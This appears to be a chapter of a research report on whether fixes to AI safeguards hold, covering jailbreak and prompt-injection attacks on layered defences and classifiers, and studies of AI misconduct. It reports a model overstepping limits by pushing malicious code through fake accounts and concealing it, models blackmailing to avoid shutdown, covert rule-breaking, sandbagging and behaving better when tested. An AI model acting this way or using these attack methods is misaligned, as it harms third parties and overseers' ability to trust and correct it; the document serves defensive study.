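Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged whether the answers were harmful and usable in the real world. Nasr and colleagues warn that such automated judges can be unreliable. But even if half of the successes on AdvBench were misjudged, the success rate would still be about 44%, more than ten times the original figure.

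Whatever the exact split, a low score on the original requests was poor evidence that a model recognises harmful purposes. A model could get a low score by reacting to words like "steal" without understanding what the user wants. If developers also train on requests like these, their models may learn to do this. Golchin and Wetter think this is likely because a method based only on public test sets worked on models from many companies, but they had no access to those companies' training data.

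AdvBench also has fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. By one measure of similarity, more than 45% of its 520 requests are nearly identical to another. Using a somewhat looser measure, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of close copies and had 207 left. If a defence blocked all 520 requests and they were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate on similar requests below about 0.6%. With 207 requests, the limit would be about 1.4%. Neither limit applies to requests worded less obviously.

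### Layers that share a weakness

Developers often combine several defences because individual ones are weak. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the three layers stop no more attacks than one would.

Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layered defence for a system that answers questions by looking up documents. The first layer screened documents for suspicious features. The second ranked the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seemed, partly by checking whether they agreed with one another. The third compared answers from three models, each made by a different company. The researchers' attacker targeted 100 questions, adding five false documents for each to a collection of 2.7 million passages.

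On the fixed test, the three-layer defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. The first layer accounted for nearly all of the drop, blocking the planted false documents for 99 of the 100 questions. The researchers then changed only the layout of those documents, and the first layer blocked none of them. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against all three layers, compared with 56% against an undefended system.

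The other layers failed because they relied on the same retrieved documents. When most of those documents were false, they were consistent with one another, so the second layer rated them as more trustworthy than the true ones. If the three models disagreed, the third layer discarded the lowest-rated document, which was often a true one, and queried the models again. The models came from different companies but were given the same false documents, and in a separate experiment their agreement reached 96% when the attack was succeeding about 99% of the time.

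Mohanty and colleagues conclude that on this collection their defence was worse than none. That seems too harsh, because the new layout also made the attack weaker. An attacker facing no defence would use the original layout, which worked 79% of the time, so the defence reduced the attacker's best success rate from 79% to 62%. On a second collection of documents, it reduced that rate from 89% to 85%. These gains are small for a defence that had seemed to eliminate the attack. The researchers now favour another team's design, in which the system answers from each document separately and then combines the answers, so that one false document can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

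Attackers can also defeat layered defences one layer at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed a language model between two safety classifiers, one checking requests and the other checking answers. The best version stopped every attack from three existing methods on a set of clearly dangerous requests. They then developed a separate way past each component, and the combined attack succeeded 71% of the time.

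The attacker in McKenzie and colleagues' study could tell which component had blocked each attempt. That information can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. For example, a thief opening a lock with three ten-position dials may need 1,000 tries if he learns only whether the lock has opened, but 30 are enough if each dial clicks at the right position. The researchers therefore recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever component caused it.

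Hiding that information helps, but it may not be enough. In a second experiment, the researchers developed their attack on a substitute system and then used it on the original, where it succeeded 33% of the time. They saved time by checking which candidate attacks worked on the original's separate components, so an attacker without that access would need more trial and error.

Layers that work in different ways can catch an attack aimed at only one of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a small test of 20 inputs written to evade one prompt-injection detector. That detector missed all 20, but a stack of different detectors caught them all. However, nobody had tried to evade the whole stack in that test. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still got past several detectors used together.

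### Are adaptive tests too harsh?

A designer whose defence has failed an adaptive test might object that real attackers know less than researchers do. For example, Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the models' internal numbers, and the search program that Nasr and colleagues ran against the detectors received each detector's confidence score. Few people attacking a commercial system would have either.

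But attackers with less information often succeeded too. Contestants in the competition beat every challenge without knowing whether the agent they were attacking had a defence. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. Mohanty and colleagues' attacker needed only to read a description of the first layer. Designs also leak or become public, so security engineers usually assume that attackers know them.

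The objection that these attacks take many attempts is weaker. When the search program beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts. Against the defended versions of the two models in the table, the typical number ranged from 14 to 110. Someone using a program could make that many attempts in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed and suspended the account.

Several of the broken defences were research prototypes that no company relied on, but others were products or tools, including Model Armor and PromptGuard. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in the safeguards on two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking their components separately.

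The choice of defences is a better reason for caution. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent decides what actions to take before it reads any outside material, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. If a user asks such an agent to summarise an email, it plans to open the email and write a summary, and nothing in the email can add "send a payment" to the plan. The twelve failures are therefore evidence about defences meant to recognise or resist attacks, not about those that limit what an attack can achieve. However, an agent that plans in advance can't do jobs where the next step depends on what it reads.

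A defence that eventually breaks may still have made the attack harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts before a success from 13 to 46, and 29% of the scenarios withstood all 800 attempts. In the competition, MELON cut the share of successful attempts on one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips to develop their strongest attack. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $1,500, enough to deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

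Those gains were uneven. Prompt Sandwiching barely changed the number of attempts attackers needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with GPT-5 Mini the number fell from 58 to 38. PIGuard made attackers work about three and a half times as hard, but it also blocked so much harmless material that Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

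## When fixing known attacks makes the next one harder

A defence that a skilled research team can break may still stop people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and the team may need a week to break it instead of an afternoon. Whether that is enough depends on who is attacking and how much harm one successful attack can do.

### One example of each jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a safety classifier can learn from a single example of a jailbreak. They expected attackers to keep finding new jailbreaks, so they proposed that developers watch for each new kind and quickly block every jailbreak of that kind.

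When someone finds a working jailbreak, a language model summarises the method and writes 1,000 more prompts in the same style, asking for various other harmful things. The developer then trains a safety classifier on these prompts, mixed with harmless ones so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six jailbreaking methods and three models. They gave the classifier one successful example of each method, then tested it on new prompts that used either the same method or an unseen variant. One method, for instance, was to write the request in a simple code, and the variant used a different code. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the original methods and 93.6% for the variants. If half the attempts had worked before, about one in 500 would work afterwards with the original methods, and about one in 31 with the variants.

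The classifier let through an average of about 1.3% of attacks when it was trained on 1,000 machine-written prompts per method, compared with 12% without them. A cruder fix using text-matching rules also cut the success of the original methods more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the classifier did.

This is good evidence for Coverage within an attack family, but not for new families, because the classifier was trained on attacks from the same family as each one in the test. The test may also have been a little easy. Peng and colleagues used different harmful requests for training and testing, but took them all from AdvBench, and Golchin and Wetter later found that nearly half the requests in AdvBench closely resemble another.

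The attackers in the experiment didn't adapt to the defence, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who knew how it worked might find ways to exploit it. The developer also has to notice a successful jailbreak before responding to it. The researchers write that rapid response alone may be inadequate if one harmful answer can do great damage.

### Starting from the harm

A developer can also train a classifier on the information it wants to withhold, without waiting for a jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of allowed subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turned the list into a large set of sample requests and answers, and the researchers added translations, rewordings and versions in the style of known jailbreaks.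 They trained two classifiers on this data, one that checks requests and another that reads each answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

The main target was the *universal jailbreak*, a single jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Someone with little training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed, correct answers. If a jailbreak works on 80% of questions and the person needs 20 answers, the chance of getting them all at the first attempt is only about 1%, an obstacle that a universal jailbreak removes.

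Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None obtained all ten answers, even when the researchers counted answers half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a software bug that kept sending text for a short time after a classifier flagged it.

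That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a more usable version that the researchers then built and tested on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours and the low refusal rate come from different versions of the system, though people sometimes quote them together.

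In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer questions, this time eight about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They used familiar methods such as codes, role play and replacing alarming words with innocent ones.

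The earlier test, in which none of 183 people succeeded, did not rule out a later universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per person. In the later test, 339 people produced one universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%, although the two tests used different questions.

Anthropic points out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants how well they were doing, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so nobody lost a promising method halfway through.

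### A fix aimed at the reason

Further testing revealed two more ways past these classifiers. Some attackers split a request across harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in disguised terms that meant little without the request. Both methods exploited the fact that one classifier read the request and the other read only the answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and answer together. Like the second Windows printing patch, this addresses the reason the attacks worked. It increased the computation needed to run the system by about 50%, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple program that reads the main model's internal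 calculations as the model writes.

The table shows how each system fared against paid testers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
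| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's jailbreak rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but it is based on a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The three newer systems together provide firmer evidence, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. Some of that improvement may come from other changes, since the researchers also used newer models and changed the questions and prizes.

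The final system refuses ordinary requests about a third less often than the earlier pair in the table (0.05% against 0.073%). Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the final system with the 0.38% refusal rate of 2025. The saving in cost is much larger than the one-third drop in refusals, because the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. None of the paid testers had found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. The final system's clean record is therefore good evidence that it resists the sort of people who join such programmes, but weaker evidence that it resists specialists.

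Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. The researchers measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two attacks that broke up requests and disguised answers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Someone following its instructions for a dangerous chemical process would get many more of the steps wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

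### How long an expert needs

The time a skilled person needs to break a system reflects a would-be attacker's concerns better than an attack success rate does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests the government body has run since November 2023. According to UKTN (2025), the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. Computer Weekly notes that the rise took place across several generations of models. The testers still found a way past every system they tried, and some companies' systems were much better protected than others.

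A fortyfold rise would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours. That would put off someone merely curious, but a criminal group could pay an expert for a day's work. The figure also doesn't show how much of the rise came from fixing known jailbreaks, because other changes may have made newer models better at recognising harmful requests.

These hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody has posted online takes minutes. Extra hours therefore help most when the developer also closes jailbreaks quickly. In a simple example, an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak whenever the last one stops working, and the developer closes each one after ten hours. If finding one takes ten minutes, the attacker has a working jailbreak 98% of the time. If it takes 30 hours, the share falls to 25%, and it falls to about 3% if the developer also cuts the repair time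 to one hour. An attacker would do better by keeping several jailbreaks in reserve or using one the developer never noticed.

### What real attackers do

Testers are paid to find new methods, but many attackers don't need them. In August 2026 Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, described prompt logs that hackers and fraudsters had left behind while using AI models. They commonly claimed to own the system they were attacking, or said the work was part of a contest or an authorised search for flaws. Some split a harmful job into parts and spread them over several sessions. Talos found no elaborate codes or other sophisticated tricks.

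Many of these attackers use methods that developers have known about for years, so coverage seems to hold for them. But the safeguards mostly failed anyway. One user with little understanding of programming, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted software to flood websites with traffic. He said he was testing his own network, and the model wrote the basic tool. It objected when his purpose became clearer, after he already had what he needed.

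A false claim to own a system is hard to detect because security testers make the same claim truthfully. If 98 of every 100 people who say they own a system really do, a classifier that blocks all 100 stops two attackers and turns away 98 customers. Rewording the classifier won't help much, because the difference between the two groups lies outside the conversation. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof of who the user is or who controls the target.

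Cisco Talos also saw one person give up on a model that refused and use an uncensored version to finish the task. The developer of the first model could count the refusal as a success for its safeguards, but the person still got what they wanted. As with the terrorists who may have moved from hijacking to kidnapping, the benefit to the public depends on how well the substitute serves the attacker.

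Attackers' methods are probably less simple, on the whole, than those in the logs. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and an expert who had found a new jailbreak would have good reason to delete them.

Old methods also dominate AI-assisted attacks on ordinary computer systems. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. These attackers used AI as a tool rather than trying to bypass an AI system's safeguards, but the case for fixing known faults is the same. An organisation that had installed its patches and cancelled old passwords would have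 escaped most of the harm without having to predict new kinds of attack.

A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which nobody had planted a flaw. Attackers reuse old weaknesses because that is the easiest way in, but AI may soon make new ones just as easy to find.

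### Do safeguards put anyone off?

Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on AI models, doubts that making attacks harder achieves much. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he writes that safeguards in live contests did not dissuade people, even if it took them a bit longer to get through. He thinks such safeguards probably make their buyers overconfident, which amounts to calling them security theatre. He sells courses and testing services in this field. He also worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on adaptive attacks, so his view is not independent of the experiments in the last section.

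People enter a contest to break something, may win money, and don't risk arrest, so their persistence is weak evidence of how long a teenager who wants a forbidden answer in the next five minutes would keep trying. Even so, 335 of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge gave up or ran out of time before clearing all eight levels.

The logs from Cisco Talos don't settle the matter, because the safeguards in them rarely stopped anyone. It would help to know how many ordinary users give up after a refusal, how many try again, and how many go to another model. A developer could collect the first two figures from its own records but would struggle to get the third.

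Schulhoff has a better argument about companies that build chatbots on someone else's model. If a shop adds a safeguard to its customer-service bot, a person looking for weapons information can ask the original model instead. The safeguard may spare the shop some embarrassment, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Only the company that made the model can do much about what the model reveals.

### A thousand amateurs and five experts

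The disagreement is partly about which attackers matter. Suppose 1,000 casual attackers and 5 experts each try once to break a system. Before a fix, the casual attackers succeed 20% of the time and the experts 90%. The fix cuts those rates to 1% and 80%. The expected number of successes before the fix is

1,000 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.90 = 204.5

and afterwards it is

1,000 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.80 = 14

The fix has prevented 93% of the successful attacks. If each successful attack lets a fraudster steal $1,000, expected losses fall from $204,500 to $14,000, and the developer should be pleased with that.

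If a single success could kill thousands of people, the developer needs to know the chance of at least one. Assuming that the attempts are independent, the chance that all five experts fail after the fix is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, so at least one success is still almost certain, as it was before the fix. To reduce the risk from the experts alone to even odds, the developer would have to cut their success rate to about 13%. Even with no experts, the casual attackers' success rate would have to fall below 0.07% to reach even odds, because there are so many of them.

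A developer could truthfully announce a 93% reduction whether the risk is fraud or a weapon. That figure is most of what the public needs to know about fraud, but it would give false assurance about a weapon.

Real cases often fall between these two. Building a weapon takes materials and skill as well as getting past a safeguard, so the casual attackers' ten successes might not lead to a weapon. If the attacker needs to ask many questions over several weeks, the developer has more chances to notice. But if one of the experts posts a jailbreak online and it works for 20% of the casual attackers, the number of successes goes back above 200 until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

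### Limiting what an agent can do

A defence that limits the harm from a successful attack doesn't have to stop every expert attacker. Schulhoff argues that agents are harder than chatbots to defend through training. A developer can train a chatbot never to discuss chemical weapons, but an email assistant has to send some messages and not others, depending on what its user wants.

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, keeps the user's instructions apart from everything else the agent reads. If a user asks an assistant to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's latest email, one model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, find the invoice and send it. A second model reads the email and picks out the address, but it can't send or open anything. Ordinary software runs the program.

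If the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox, the second model may well follow it. But that model can only return text where the program expects an address. The order can't add a fifth step, however cleverly the attacker words it, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email.

The attacker could still get the second model to return a false address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks a set of rules before every action, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. One rule might stop the agent from sending a confidential file to an address taken from an outside email unless the user confirms it. Restricting which tools an agent can use is cruder, because an agent allowed to send email can send private data to a stranger.

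*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and a method that restricts the agent's tools on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks and attacks for AI agents. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer of the ordinary tasks, a drop the paper describes as comparatively modest. Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, among other defences.

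CaMeL's protection depends on how well somebody writes the rules for each tool. Rules that are too loose can let private data leak, and rules that are too strict make the agent ask for confirmation so often that users may approve requests without reading them. An attacker can also do harm without adding a step or breaking a rule. For example, text hidden in an email can make the agent's summary of it false, and the user may act on that summary.

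The software that runs the program can have weaknesses too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. Some of Python's features make it hard to analyse a program before it runs. This rules out strong guarantees about where information can flow, so the paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Separating trusted from untrusted input inside each agent may not protect a system with several agents. In the example in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker hides instructions in a database, and one agent passes them to another. If the second agent treats the first agent's message as if it came from the user, it trusts the attacker's instructions.

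### What a developer can claim after a fix

A developer who wants to claim more than "this jailbreak no longer works" should first explain why it worked and show that the fix addresses the cause. Cunningham and colleagues could do this because they knew that their classifiers had been checking the two halves of a conversation separately. If the fix also stops variants that the engineers never saw, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the developer can make a claim about that attack family.

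To claim that the next attack will be harder, the developer needs people to attack the repaired system with enough time and freedom to change their methods. Readers also need to know who those people were, because a thousand hours from bounty hunters is a different test from a thousand hours from specialists with automated tools, as the footnote about the two-stage classifiers shows. Even then, the result will go out of date as attackers learn and their tools improve, so the developer has to keep watching for new jailbreaks and be able to fix them before they cause much harm.

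Developers need evidence from actual use to claim that fewer people will be harmed, because attackers may move to another model and a stricter safeguard may turn away honest users. With that evidence, developers can fairly call a system safer if most attackers reuse old methods and each successful attack does little harm, even though experts can still break it.

If one successful attack would be a catastrophe, how well the average attacker does hardly matters. The developer needs either strong evidence that the best attackers fail, which a few thousand hours of testing can't provide, or a limit on what they could do if they succeeded. The designer of an agent can often set such a limit by restricting the agent's actions. For a chatbot, the surest way to limit the harm would be to use a model that doesn't have the dangerous knowledge.

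## Training away a misbehaviour that has been observed

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. An AI agent might cheat on a task, lie about its progress or break into a computer it has no permission to use, because that gets the job done. Developers usually respond by training the model further, rewarding it for behaving well in situations like the one where it went wrong. They then test it in that situation again. No attacker adapts to this fix, but Stability can still fail because the model may learn something narrower than its developer intended.

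### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, gave a general reason to expect this, which is set out in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. If an AI considers a plan best and its designers add a penalty to rule that plan out, the next-best plan may be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

Arbital's example is an AI told to produce human happiness. Say it gives 100 points to secretly dosing everyone with an opioid, 98 to using a different drug, and 60 to helping people make friends. The designers notice the first plan and forbid opioids, so the AI chooses the other drug. It will help people make friends only after the designers have found and forbidden every harmful plan that scores more than 60.

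The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses whichever plan best serves some goal.
2. The fix rules out one class of plans but leaves the goal unchanged.
3. Another plan serves the goal nearly as well, and the system can find it.
4. That plan is harmful for much the same reason as the forbidden one.

If all four hold, the system will do something similar and also harmful.

The first premise does not always hold, because some misbehaviour is more like a habit than a plan. A chatbot that swears because its training text was full of rude forum posts isn't trying to achieve anything by swearing, so training it to stop won't make it look for another way to offend people.

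The second premise is true of a penalty that designers add to a fixed goal, but further training alters the model itself and can change what it favours. The third premise fails if an agent has only three tools and its designers can check every way of using them. It also fails if the developer makes an honest alternative attractive enough, for instance by rewarding an agent almost as much for reporting that it couldn't finish a task as for finishing it. The fourth fails if the next-best plan is harmless, as when a student who can no longer copy the answers decides to study.

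The argument therefore applies best when a capable system has a hard task and is under strong pressure to finish it, and the fix forbids one route. We need experiments to find out whether training acts like such a fix or changes the system's goal.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published one such experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to reduce scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. They measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

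Researchers gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then ran 26 tests covering more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. If the training had only stopped particular kinds of covert action, the models should have found others in these unfamiliar situations, so the roughly thirtyfold fall is evidence that the training reduced covert action more generally.

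The training did not remove the behaviour completely. An agent that acts covertly 0.4% of the time would still do so about four times in 1,000 temptations like those in the tests, and further red-teaming found more failures. Schoen and colleagues also did not address the hardest case, a model that already has hidden aims and behaves well in training to protect them.

Schoen and colleagues also could not rule out that the models' recognition of the tests caused part of the fall. Models like o3 write out their reasoning before they act, and these two often wrote that their conduct was probably being tested, more so after the anti-scheming training. To test the effect of this, the researchers edited the reasoning and had the models continue from it. Covert actions became rarer when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it didn't.

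### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

Ten months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could hack by having each one look for a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs.

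In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, and when someone publicly challenged it, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. This is close to the situation Yudkowsky described, because the agent still had its goal but seemed to have no permitted way to reach it. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since UK AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

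### Replaying the incident

Retraining the model and repeating the same exercise would prove little, because a narrow fix would pass as easily as a broad one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) learned more by varying what the model knew.

Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work so far into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the outside world so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise.

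After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For three of those five, the gap between answers and actions was small or absent when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

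A developer who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have thought it safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages it, though they had no access to the training. If they are right, forbidding a model to harm real people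 may not help much, because the model can conclude that the people it would harm are simulated.

The researchers also used 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was specific to this exercise. Each scenario had a hard hacking task and an outside project that the model had no permission to touch. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it stopped before that point.

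| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
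| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further, and OpenAI's next two models did. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

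Building new scenarios from an old incident has practical value. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that an early version of this test had already exposed the problem in GPT-6 Astra. The model's stated reasons for attacking included that nobody had explicitly forbidden it and that it was the only route left. The researchers then took ten scenarios that had often provoked attacks and added a line saying that anything not listed as within the rules was outside them. With this general rule, the number of runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

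### Better conduct or recognition of the test?

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains the fall.

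A little arithmetic shows why the attack rate can't settle the matter. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. Then

attack rate = *s* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Mythos 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, so its 60% attack rate is probably close to its rate when it doesn't recognise one. A successor could behave just as badly when unaware of a test but never attack when it recognises one. If it recognised 90% of tests, it would attack in only 6% of test runs, a tenfold improvement that would not carry over to real use.

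Recognising tests could explain the lowest scores on its own only if the recognition were nearly perfect. A model that still attacked in 60% of the runs it didn't recognise as tests would have to recognise 99.5% of them to match Mythos 5.1's score of 0.3%. A mixture of recognition and better conduct is more plausible. A model that recognised 97% of the tests and attacked in 10% of the rest would also score 0.3%. Its attack rate in unrecognised runs would have fallen from 60% to 10%, but its attack rate in real use would still be about 30 times its test score.

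A model can also look worse than it is if it believes its surroundings are artificial. It may attack because it thinks it is in a simulated hacking exercise with no real victim. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. But Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing people as simulated, and OpenAI found that models stated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its everyday internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

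Researchers have several ways to tell whether a model is behaving better or just recognising a test. They can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but it may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this inside six models whose internal calculations can be inspected. In each model, a probe reading those calculations would pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test and one ordinary prompt at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

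Such a signal is only a rough guide, but it allows a better experiment. Researchers can weaken the signal while the model works, a technique called steering, and see whether misconduct rises. If it stays rare, better conduct becomes the more likely explanation. They would also need to test unrelated changes of the same size, because disturbing a model's calculations can alter its behaviour for other reasons. Editing the written reasoning, as Schoen and colleagues did, tests something similar without access to the model's internals, but it misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

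Testers can also make the scenarios more realistic. If a low attack rate reflects good conduct, it should stay low as the signs of a test disappear. Removing those signs gets harder as models get better at spotting them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. Records of real use avoid this problem, but serious misconduct may be so rare in real use that developers would need an enormous number of records to measure it.

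### Training on the test or on the reasons

The anti-scheming results suggest that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has compared different kinds of training directly. In 2025 the company tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several developers sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, using the blackmail dilemma and two similar ones as tests.

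The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas much like those in the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining the unethical option. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

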